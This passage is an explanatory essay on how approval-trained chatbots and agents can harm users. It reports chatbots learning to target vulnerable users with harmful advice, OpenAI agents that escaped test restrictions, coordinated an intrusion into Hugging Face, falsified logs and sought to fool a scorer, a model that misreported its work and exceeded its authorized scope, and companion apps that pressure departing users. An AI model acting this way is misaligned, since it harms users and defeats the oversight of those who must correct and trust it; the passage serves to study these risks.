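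The cues that identify vulnerable users can be arbitrary. In one follow-up, the notes described vulnerable users as liking red and other users as liking blue, and the model learned the harmful behavior faster than when the notes implied gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that calling a user gullible makes the model more careful at first. In another follow-up, the two kinds of user started out identically, so the model could tell them apart only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

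In these follow-ups, though, half of the users were vulnerable, and vulnerable users are much harder to identify when they are rare. With the invented ratings above, encouragement gains 4 points with a vulnerable user and loses 5 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 5 in 9. If half of all users are vulnerable, a slight hint is enough to raise the chance above 5 in 9, but if only 2 percent are, the hint has to be about 61 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. Explicit notes on someone's character can be that strong a hint, but a few lines of ordinary chat may not be.

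The 2 percent result therefore depends on how much information the model has about each user. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its reply.

### What an audit would find

Suppose an auditor reads 100 random conversations from a service whose chatbot mistreats the vulnerable 2 percent of users and no one else. On average, two of those conversations will involve a vulnerable user, but there is a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none will. The auditor would have to read 149 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

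One or two bad transcripts don't reveal a pattern, either. A chatbot that went wrong at random in 1 percent of conversations would produce two or more bad transcripts in about a quarter of such audits, so an auditor could reasonably attribute them to ordinary error.

An average score hardly changes when a model mistreats only a few users. If a safe conversation scores 9 out of 10 and a harmful one scores 1, mistreating 2 percent of users lowers the average from 9.00 to 8.84. A company might accept such a small drop in exchange for happier users, without realizing that the whole loss falls on a few people.

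The 2 percent figure also applies only to people who have already brought a serious problem to a therapy chatbot. If one in fifty conversations on a general-purpose chatbot is of that kind, one in 2,500 involves a vulnerable user, and an audit of 100 conversations would include an average of 0.04 such cases.

Standard tests were no better than averages at detecting the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, one of which checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests one. Scores often barely changed even in models trained with only vulnerable users, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the difference from the untrained model disappeared. In the advice setting, measured sycophancy fell as the harmful behavior increased. These tests use generic prompts that contain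 no sign that the user is vulnerable.

An auditor who suspected targeting could detect it much more easily by reading only conversations with users whose notes suggest dependence. Replying to a reader of their post, the researchers said that a company could feasibly run periodic tests with every user's stored memory, and that this would probably catch some but not all of the harm. An outside evaluator usually has neither the notes nor the conversations the company trained on.

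An audit that checks only first replies can also miss problems that appear later in a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful social behavior in 22 models, cites reports that such behavior becomes more common as a conversation goes on. It also collects real ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply followed the test's rules but a later one broke them.

Reading a model's reasoning might not help much. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the prompt included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. This is the closest the study comes to distorted care, because the model's reasoning expresses concern for the person it is harming.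 But the evidence is weak, because the researchers had to press the model hard about its deeper motives to get more than vague answers, and written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

### What two safeguards achieved

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

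The other safeguard was a second model that, before training, removed conversations it judged harmful. This helped in some settings, though no version solved the problem. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the milder ones that remained.

Filtering stopped the chatbot in the booking setting from lying about reservations, but the chatbot then began talking users out of wanting them. It told a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring. The user would have discovered a lie on turning up without a ticket, but a user who has lost interest in the festival has no false booking to discover. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole because the incentive remains, so the behavior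 that a detector removes can come back in a subtler form.

### From simulated users to real ones

Simulated users let researchers run experiments that would be unethical with real people, such as rewarding a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. Researchers can also run the same simulated person twice and change a single trait, which makes for unusually clean comparisons. The study shows that ordinary training on user approval can lead a chatbot to target users who reward harmful replies, if it can identify them. It can't show how many real people are like that, or how often they would give a thumbs-up to advice that was hurting them.

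Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which real people gave the feedback and models learned to convince them of wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

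Studies that use simulated users can also assume the harm they would need to explain. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots reinforce one-sided attachment, and some of its simulated users follow a script of growing dependence. They first defer to the chatbot on minor matters, later ask it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and finally say that they find it hard to decide without it. Because the dependence is scripted, the test can measure how a chatbot responds to it, but not whether the chatbot would have made anyone dependent. Measuring that requires human participants, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested people in the US, the UK and India.

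In the closest test on a real product, Meta trained a model to predict which replies from its Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, or "Love" reaction, from users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). It then combined these predictions with separate scores for helpfulness and safety to form the reward for training a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. Meta randomly assigned real users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

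| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A model trained to earn heart reactions from users learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart when they end a chat. The version trained more aggressively on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Han and colleagues say their method increases hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users seldom reward refusals.

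The experiment confirms with real users that a model trained on approval learns to exploit the signal. The damage was far milder than in the simulations, perhaps because the helpfulness and safety scores limited it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to target particular kinds of users, since Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation and not by type of user. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people who depend on a chatbot seem most likely to be found. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the positive examples come from a small and probably unusual group of users.

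The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. Training for approval can therefore work against engagement, at least in the short run, and the two proxies can produce different faults.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that companion apps frequently send emotionally manipulative messages when a user tries to leave, and that these messages increase engagement. The study does not establish whether the messages result from training on engagement, developers' instructions, or a side effect of other training. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that one companion app, Flourish, did not use such messages, and concludes that they are a design choice. The messages are weak evidence about what training does until someone traces their cause.

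In 2024, Williams and colleagues noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They say such training could have caused the behavior in one of these cases, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Rewards spread over many turns

None of the harm in the simulations required a long horizon. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on one or two turns. When they tried rewards covering up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

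Methods have improved since. The difficulty with a long conversation is that a single score at the end doesn't show which replies earned it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second model to estimate how much each reply contributed. One version of their method then divides the final score among the replies:

reward for reply k = wₖ × R

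R is the final score and wₖ is the share credited to reply k. The shares add up to 1. If a conversation with three replies scores 0.9 and the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the replies receive 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. An opening question that helps only at the end can now get most of the credit. Wang and colleagues tested the approach with simulated users in math tutoring, document writing and medical consultation. It made training more stable and gave better results than the alternatives they tried.

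Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained models on a wider range of multi-turn tasks. They found that how they scored a whole conversation mattered more than how they divided credit among its turns. One task was to persuade a simulated user to change their attitude. They report that their models could do better with real people than with simulated users, because people offered helpful guidance. So skills learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones, though the skill here was cooperating on a task.

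Both studies reward success at a task, and neither measures engagement or harm. But Wang and colleagues' method works with any bounded score, so a company could use it to reward a chatbot when the user comes back the next day. Han and colleagues would like to train on retention, among other signals, although they found that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict than hearts. If they become easier to predict, training on them would give chatbots long-term incentives, in addition to the harmful habits they can already learn from short-term feedback.

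### Harm that stays hidden without a plan

The therapy chatbot's behavior was hard to see because the people it harmed were pleased with it and everyone else got good service. In many stories about dangerous AI, including the one about Mink, the system instead hides its faults on purpose. A small model learned the chatbot's behavior from rewards that covered only the next turn or two, so failures can become harder to see well before AI systems plan far ahead or become superhuman at anything.

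Users may also become less likely to stop using the chatbot. Someone who has just given a reply a thumbs-up has no obvious reason to leave, and the users who would object to bad advice never receive any. There is less evidence for this effect because the simulated users gave their ratings within a single conversation. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether users would leave after losing a job or overdosing and blaming the chatbot.

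The company can still retrain or withdraw such a model, and the model does little to hide its behavior. When the researchers confronted one about giving different users different advice, it either refused to continue the conversation or admitted to tailoring its responses.

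## Deployed agents in 2026: whether current systems still fail to plan

The chatbots in those experiments caused harm without planning more than a turn or two ahead. In August 2025, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares conceded much the same about ChatGPT, using the hedge fund manager as their example.

In another case on the same page, a chatbot drew a man named Allan Brooks into a delusion. He got out of it partly by asking a second chatbot, which had not been part of that conversation and quickly recognized the first one's claims as baseless. New York Times journalists then found that the second chatbot could slip into the same behavior once a conversation had drifted. This looks like a system responding to the current text rather than working toward a later goal.

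The concession was about chatbots that answer one message at a time. Companies now also sell agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, gives agents more than a hundred software tasks and rates each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon should finish most tasks that take an expert twenty minutes and fail most that take ten hours.

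A twelve-hour task is one that would take a person twelve hours, regardless of how long the agent spends on it. This horizon is also different from the one in training.

The most recent model with a firm time-horizon estimate from METR is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to about 12 in March after correcting a statistical mistake. METR currently estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. As of October 2026, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without horizon estimates.

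The measure seems fairly stable within its range. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, the results generally fell within the old margins of error. The measure is less reliable for the longest tasks. Metavert recounts a review of tasks longer than eight hours in which at least 16 percent of the apparent successes were illegitimate, so some of the measured progress comes from models getting better at cheating.

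An agent can also get through longer tasks without getting better at choosing what to do next. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small open model before and after training that rewarded it only for the outcome of a whole task. In identical situations, the trained model picked the better next step only 47 percent of the time in a coding task and 43 percent in a grid game. But when the researchers inserted a mistake first, it picked the better step about two-thirds of the time. After such a mistake, it completed the coding task in 38.5 percent of attempts, compared with 22.9 percent for the untrained model.

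A made-up example shows how much it helps an agent to recover from mistakes. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and the agent has a 2 percent chance of making a mistake at each step. If every mistake is fatal, the agent finishes 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If it can recover from half of its mistakes, it finishes 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), even though it makes mistakes just as often.

A long time horizon therefore partly measures persistence. But training of this kind isn't myopic, because the final reward counts toward every step that led to it.

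### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

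OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

METR judged that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident came from those 198.

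Within about four hours, the agents found a general way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool that check, which led to the break-in. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

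This was planning by any ordinary standard. Agents divided up the work, handed out assignments and waited when another agent asked them to. One agent organized much of the project. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Krueger and colleagues' tests for myopia looked for a system giving up reward now to gain more later. These agents went further, because much of the later gain would have gone to other agents.

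The group was loosely organized, though. OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Some refused to join, including one that reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." Another agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its assignment, then carried on after a different agent posted "GO".

OpenAI traces part of the behavior to training. Persistence was one of the traits it had trained into the research model that did most of the damage. Elaborate forms of cheating also became more common during one of that model's training runs, and training then reinforced them. The system was again pursuing a proxy, this time a test score, but it could now plan for days.

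Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to notice sooner. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter account of the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but leaders handling the July outage did not know how much it mattered |
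| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | An alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Set up a new board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
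| July 16–17 | Were working their way into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and a day later it connected them to Hugging Face |

OpenAI thus took nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that its own agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents for this reason.

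Nobody stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and METR does not know why so many ended together. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the test from running, and on July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model.

METR's work also had limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

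The incident is indirect evidence about consumer products. The research model was never meant for release, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT‑5.6 Sol, the one commercial model involved. According to OpenAI's own figure, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The test also had no users for an agent to try to retain.

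### Why OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT‑6 Astra, which it described as better than GPT‑5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The next version, GPT‑6.1 Astra, was worse at this. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it in late September.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI's tests found more deceptive behavior in GPT‑6.1 Astra than in its predecessor. The model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them.

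According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes kept going by using outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline.

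Both articles rely on one Wall Street Journal report, and neither gives rates, so it is hard to tell how large the decline was. They describe an agent that is too determined to finish the job its user gave it, whereas a flattering chatbot gives way to the user too easily. Still, an agent that misreports its own work makes failures less visible. For the user, that can be worse than flattery, because the report may be all they see of a task that took hours.

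### Agents that stay with one user

Consumer agents now keep working for the same user well beyond a single task. An agent used only for single tasks could hardly run a long campaign to keep its user. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that run on GPT‑6 Astra. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, each one has its own cloud computer, works around the clock on the goals its user has set, and applies what it learns in one app to another. The market researcher Sensor Tower estimated that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks.

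Dots have restrictions that are directly relevant to planning. An agent without an assignment looks through the user's connected apps for ways to help, but it can only read them, not send messages or change anything. Users can also decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act*, 2026).

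The assignments can be open-ended. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises "ongoing responsibilities" such as watching for apartments that fit a budget or looking for customers as a business grows. The company says it has since made Dots less likely to ask for permission a user has already given, though they still check before important actions. An agent that asks less often is more convenient, but it also works for longer without supervision.

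Ordinary ChatGPT also has a longer memory now. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a background process called "dreaming" that reviews a user's past conversations and updates what the chatbot remembers about them. The resulting profile includes things the system inferred that the user never said. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI acknowledges that the summary users can read may not show the whole profile. Users can delete memories or turn the feature off.

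The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could pick out vulnerable users because it had notes on their character. A lasting profile could serve the same purpose, although storing one is not planning. People may also come to depend more on an assistant that knows them well. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) raised that possibility when OpenAI increased personalization in May. None of this requires the system to plan, because the company chose the feature and users may find it useful.

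So some current systems can plan over long tasks, and some have months of contact with the same person. Neither the investigations of the July incident nor these accounts of consumer agents show that a deployed system has used its planning ability to keep its users. The companion apps that send manipulative messages when someone says goodbye come closest, but a single message doesn't require a plan, and nobody has traced the cause of these messages.

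Such a case would be hard to prove. Suppose a user asks an OpenAI agent to cut his monthly subscriptions, which include ChatGPT. If the agent leaves ChatGPT alone, it may be following an instruction from OpenAI, or it may have judged correctly that he uses ChatGPT every day. A researcher could repeat the request with the same service under another company's name, and vary whether the user seems about to leave. If the agent kept the subscription only when the service was OpenAI's, and mostly when the user seemed about to leave, a plan to retain him would become a serious explanation.

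Agents might not yet plan ways to keep users partly because developers mostly train them to complete tasks, and completing a task seldom depends on whether the user comes back next month. This is less true of open-ended assignments. If a company rewarded an agent for still being in use six months later, the skills it now uses to find someone an apartment would also help it keep the customer.

### What nobody would see

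The agents in July left an enormous record of what they were doing, much of it in plain words, which is some evidence that present systems don't routinely hide elaborate plans. Greenblatt adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. In the worst cases, an agent typically did something like give a malicious code change a misleading description.

The agents did try to falsify the record for the scorer, however. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents made the log show a false result for some command. All the cases Greenblatt and his colleagues saw were small trials and easy to spot. The agents also tried to edit transcripts afterward, but the investigators found no sign that they had altered the originals. An agent that did alter them would destroy the evidence that an investigation like this one depends on.

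A record also helps only if somebody reads it. OpenAI has automated monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it reached that conclusion after learning what kind of behavior to look for, and the next plan may look different.

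Written reasoning may also become less informative. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can do better on tests of its behavior while its chain of thought becomes harder to monitor. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can complete without writing out any reasoning. The result is in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which covers only mathematics. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade. A clean chain of thought now rules out less than it used to, because the model can do more work that never appears there, though this doesn't mean that Astra has hidden plans.

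Some plans would leave no trace until specific conditions triggered them. An agent might obstruct its user only when he tries to switch to a competitor and it holds his passwords. Until both conditions are met, it behaves exactly like an agent with no such tendency, so we couldn't learn what it would do from even a million conversations in which nobody tries to leave. But the absence of obstruction isn't evidence that such tendencies exist, and treating it as evidence would make the claim that they exist impossible to refute.

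Developers can create the missing situation in a test by having a simulated user say that he is leaving, but a model may tailor its behavior to the test. In July, agents that already had the correct answers spent days on what they thought the scorer wanted to see. An agent that reasons about its evaluators in this way might help a simulated user leave because it expects that to score well, so the result would be little evidence of what it does with a real user.

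## Studies of users: whether people notice harm and leave

A user's ability to leave protects them only under certain conditions:

1. They recognize that the system is harming them.
2. They have somewhere else to go for what the system gave them.
3. They can bear the cost of leaving.
4. The system no longer affects them after they have left.

The training experiments with simulated users could not test any of these, but studies of real people can.

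### People prefer the chatbot that flatters them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots approve of what their users have done. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

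The models also endorsed harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, in 47 percent of the replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a clear reply to only about a fifth of the statements about harmful acts.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum, without knowing how the forum had voted. They read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The table compares people who got flattering replies with people who got critical ones.

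| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattering ones.

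Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it. They often called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. If they had noticed that it was distorting their judgment, they would presumably have rated it lower. Participants were more skeptical of replies labeled as AI, rating them lower than the same replies labeled as human, but the label made no difference to how far flattery swayed them.

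Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot to compare with the flattering one, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the results show that people prefer endorsement to criticism, but not whether they would prefer it to tactful honesty. The researchers also asked people whether they would return, but did not track whether they did. In the live chats, some of the people who became surer they were right may have been right.

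### A perfectly rational user can still be misled

Perhaps those participants were just careless. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this by replacing the human with a simulated user who reasons perfectly. She wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out at 50 percent. The claim is in fact true. Each of the 100 rounds of conversation then goes as follows:

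1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with probability 0.7 and otherwise says they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each one supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A flattering one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if it has to.
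4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π, the chance that any given reply is flattering, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

Each reply that favors the falsehood multiplies the user's odds on it by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, she reaches 99 percent confidence once she has heard 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it. Users almost never reach that level with an impartial chatbot. The share who do is already significantly higher when π is 0.1, and it reaches one half when π is 1. The chatbot then always agrees with her, so she tends to end up believing whichever opinion she happens to voice first. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that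 π is between 0.5 and 0.7 in leading models.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot can still choose which fact to report. If the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 percent. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40 percent of the time. If π is 1, the replies favor the falsehood on average once the user is more than about 71 percent sure of it. Three more replies for the falsehood than against it are enough to make her that sure.

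Warning the user also helps. In another version, she knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates π as she goes. She goes wrong much less often, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, she still does so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery becomes so obvious that she starts to discount it. A warned user does worse with a chatbot that selects true facts than with one that makes things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

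The chatbot in this model only agrees with the latest message and has no goal of convincing anyone, so even the most myopic system could produce the result.

However, the model leaves out the most obvious remedies. The user hears only from the chatbot, and she can't stop before the 100 rounds are over. A second opinion, like the one that helped Allan Brooks, could have broken the loop. The model's user is meant to be an upper limit on how well humans could resist, but this holds only for humans who are as cut off as she is. Some people are that isolated. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

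Recognizing flattery is also different from recognizing harm. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on anyway. They cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and were happy with it. One participant said the chatbot was manipulating users, "just not in a bad way".

### The price of quitting alone

Some people find out what a product was doing to them only after they stop using it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. The people who deactivated it spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported greater well-being. After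 the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less.

If four weeks away from Facebook can lower the value people put on it, what they say while still using it is a poor guide to what they would lose by leaving. The experiment also shows that people can leave, at least when researchers arrange it, but they were already free to leave and evidently most of them needed prompting.

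One reason is that quitting alone is different from quitting together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with more than 1,000 US college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They give the main figures in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. The average user wanted $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The answers had stakes, because the researchers later made random cash offers to quit, and a student got one only if their earlier answers implied they would accept.

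They also asked about a different deal, in which every participating student at the university would quit at once. For this the average user would not need any payment, and would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram. If we set the value of a campus without the platform at zero, the two sets of answers imply the following for the average user:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
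|---|---|---|
| Everyone quits | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone stays, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |
| The student quits and everyone else stays | −$79 | −$53 |

A student in the middle row would rather be in the top row, but the only change she can make alone would put her in the bottom row. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who would have preferred a world without the platform, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. As a check, the researchers also asked students about a maps app, where being left out shouldn't matter, and only 5 percent would have preferred a world without it.

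These students knew the platform was bad for them and could have deleted it. They stayed because of what they would have lost by leaving, so warning them about the harm would not have changed much.

Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. Among TikTok users, 60 percent did, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. The $55 may also overstate what people lose by quitting alone, because people in the Facebook experiment valued Facebook less after time away from it. The trap also depends on a network of other users. A chatbot that someone talks to alone doesn't have such a network in the same sense, so any hold it has on people must come mostly from something else.

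### When the chatbot objects to a goodbye

One reason users stay may be how the chatbot responds when they try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, researchers had GPT‑4o play the user on six companion apps, exchange four messages with the chatbot, and then say goodbye. They collected 200 responses from each app. Across the five apps that used any manipulation, 37 percent of responses were manipulative, from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Some implied that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going. Others hinted at something the user would miss, or described the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm.

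The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. When the chatbot said an ordinary goodbye, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds. When it said that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Much of that message's effect came from curiosity, not enjoyment. The more forceful tactics made people angry enough to argue, though many participants answered politely even after the chatbot had tried to restrain them.

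In a later experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Intention to quit averaged 46 on a 100-point scale after a neutral goodbye, and the crude pressure of the arm-grabbing message raised it to 74. After the hint about one more thing, the tactic that held people longest, it averaged 43, no different from the neutral goodbye.

The effect was a delay of only a little more than a minute, though, and a button for ending the conversation was on the screen throughout. Delaying the end of a chat is also very different from stopping someone from deleting the app. The same paper notes that companion apps lose many of their users over the long run, which suggests that leaving them is not very hard for most people. Participants had only just met the companion, so the experiments don't show how the same words would affect someone who had talked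 to it every night for a year.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People who have used one chatbot for a long time may not accept another as a substitute. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT‑4o for most users. OpenAI had already withdrawn an excessively flattering version of GPT‑4o that April, but many users still found the version they lost in August warmer than GPT‑5. They protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT‑4o back as an option.

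*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT‑4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. Some users had spent months learning how to get good results from it and built their working routines around it. Others objected mainly to losing the choice.

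These people could easily have switched to a newer ChatGPT model or a competitor, but neither would have given them the particular model they had got used to. Lai recounts a similar pattern from the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, where some users tried to recreate their companion on another service and others mourned it as a death. Whether someone has a real alternative therefore depends partly on what they think they are losing. Long-term memory is likely to make switching harder, since a new chatbot starts without the profile that the old one built up.

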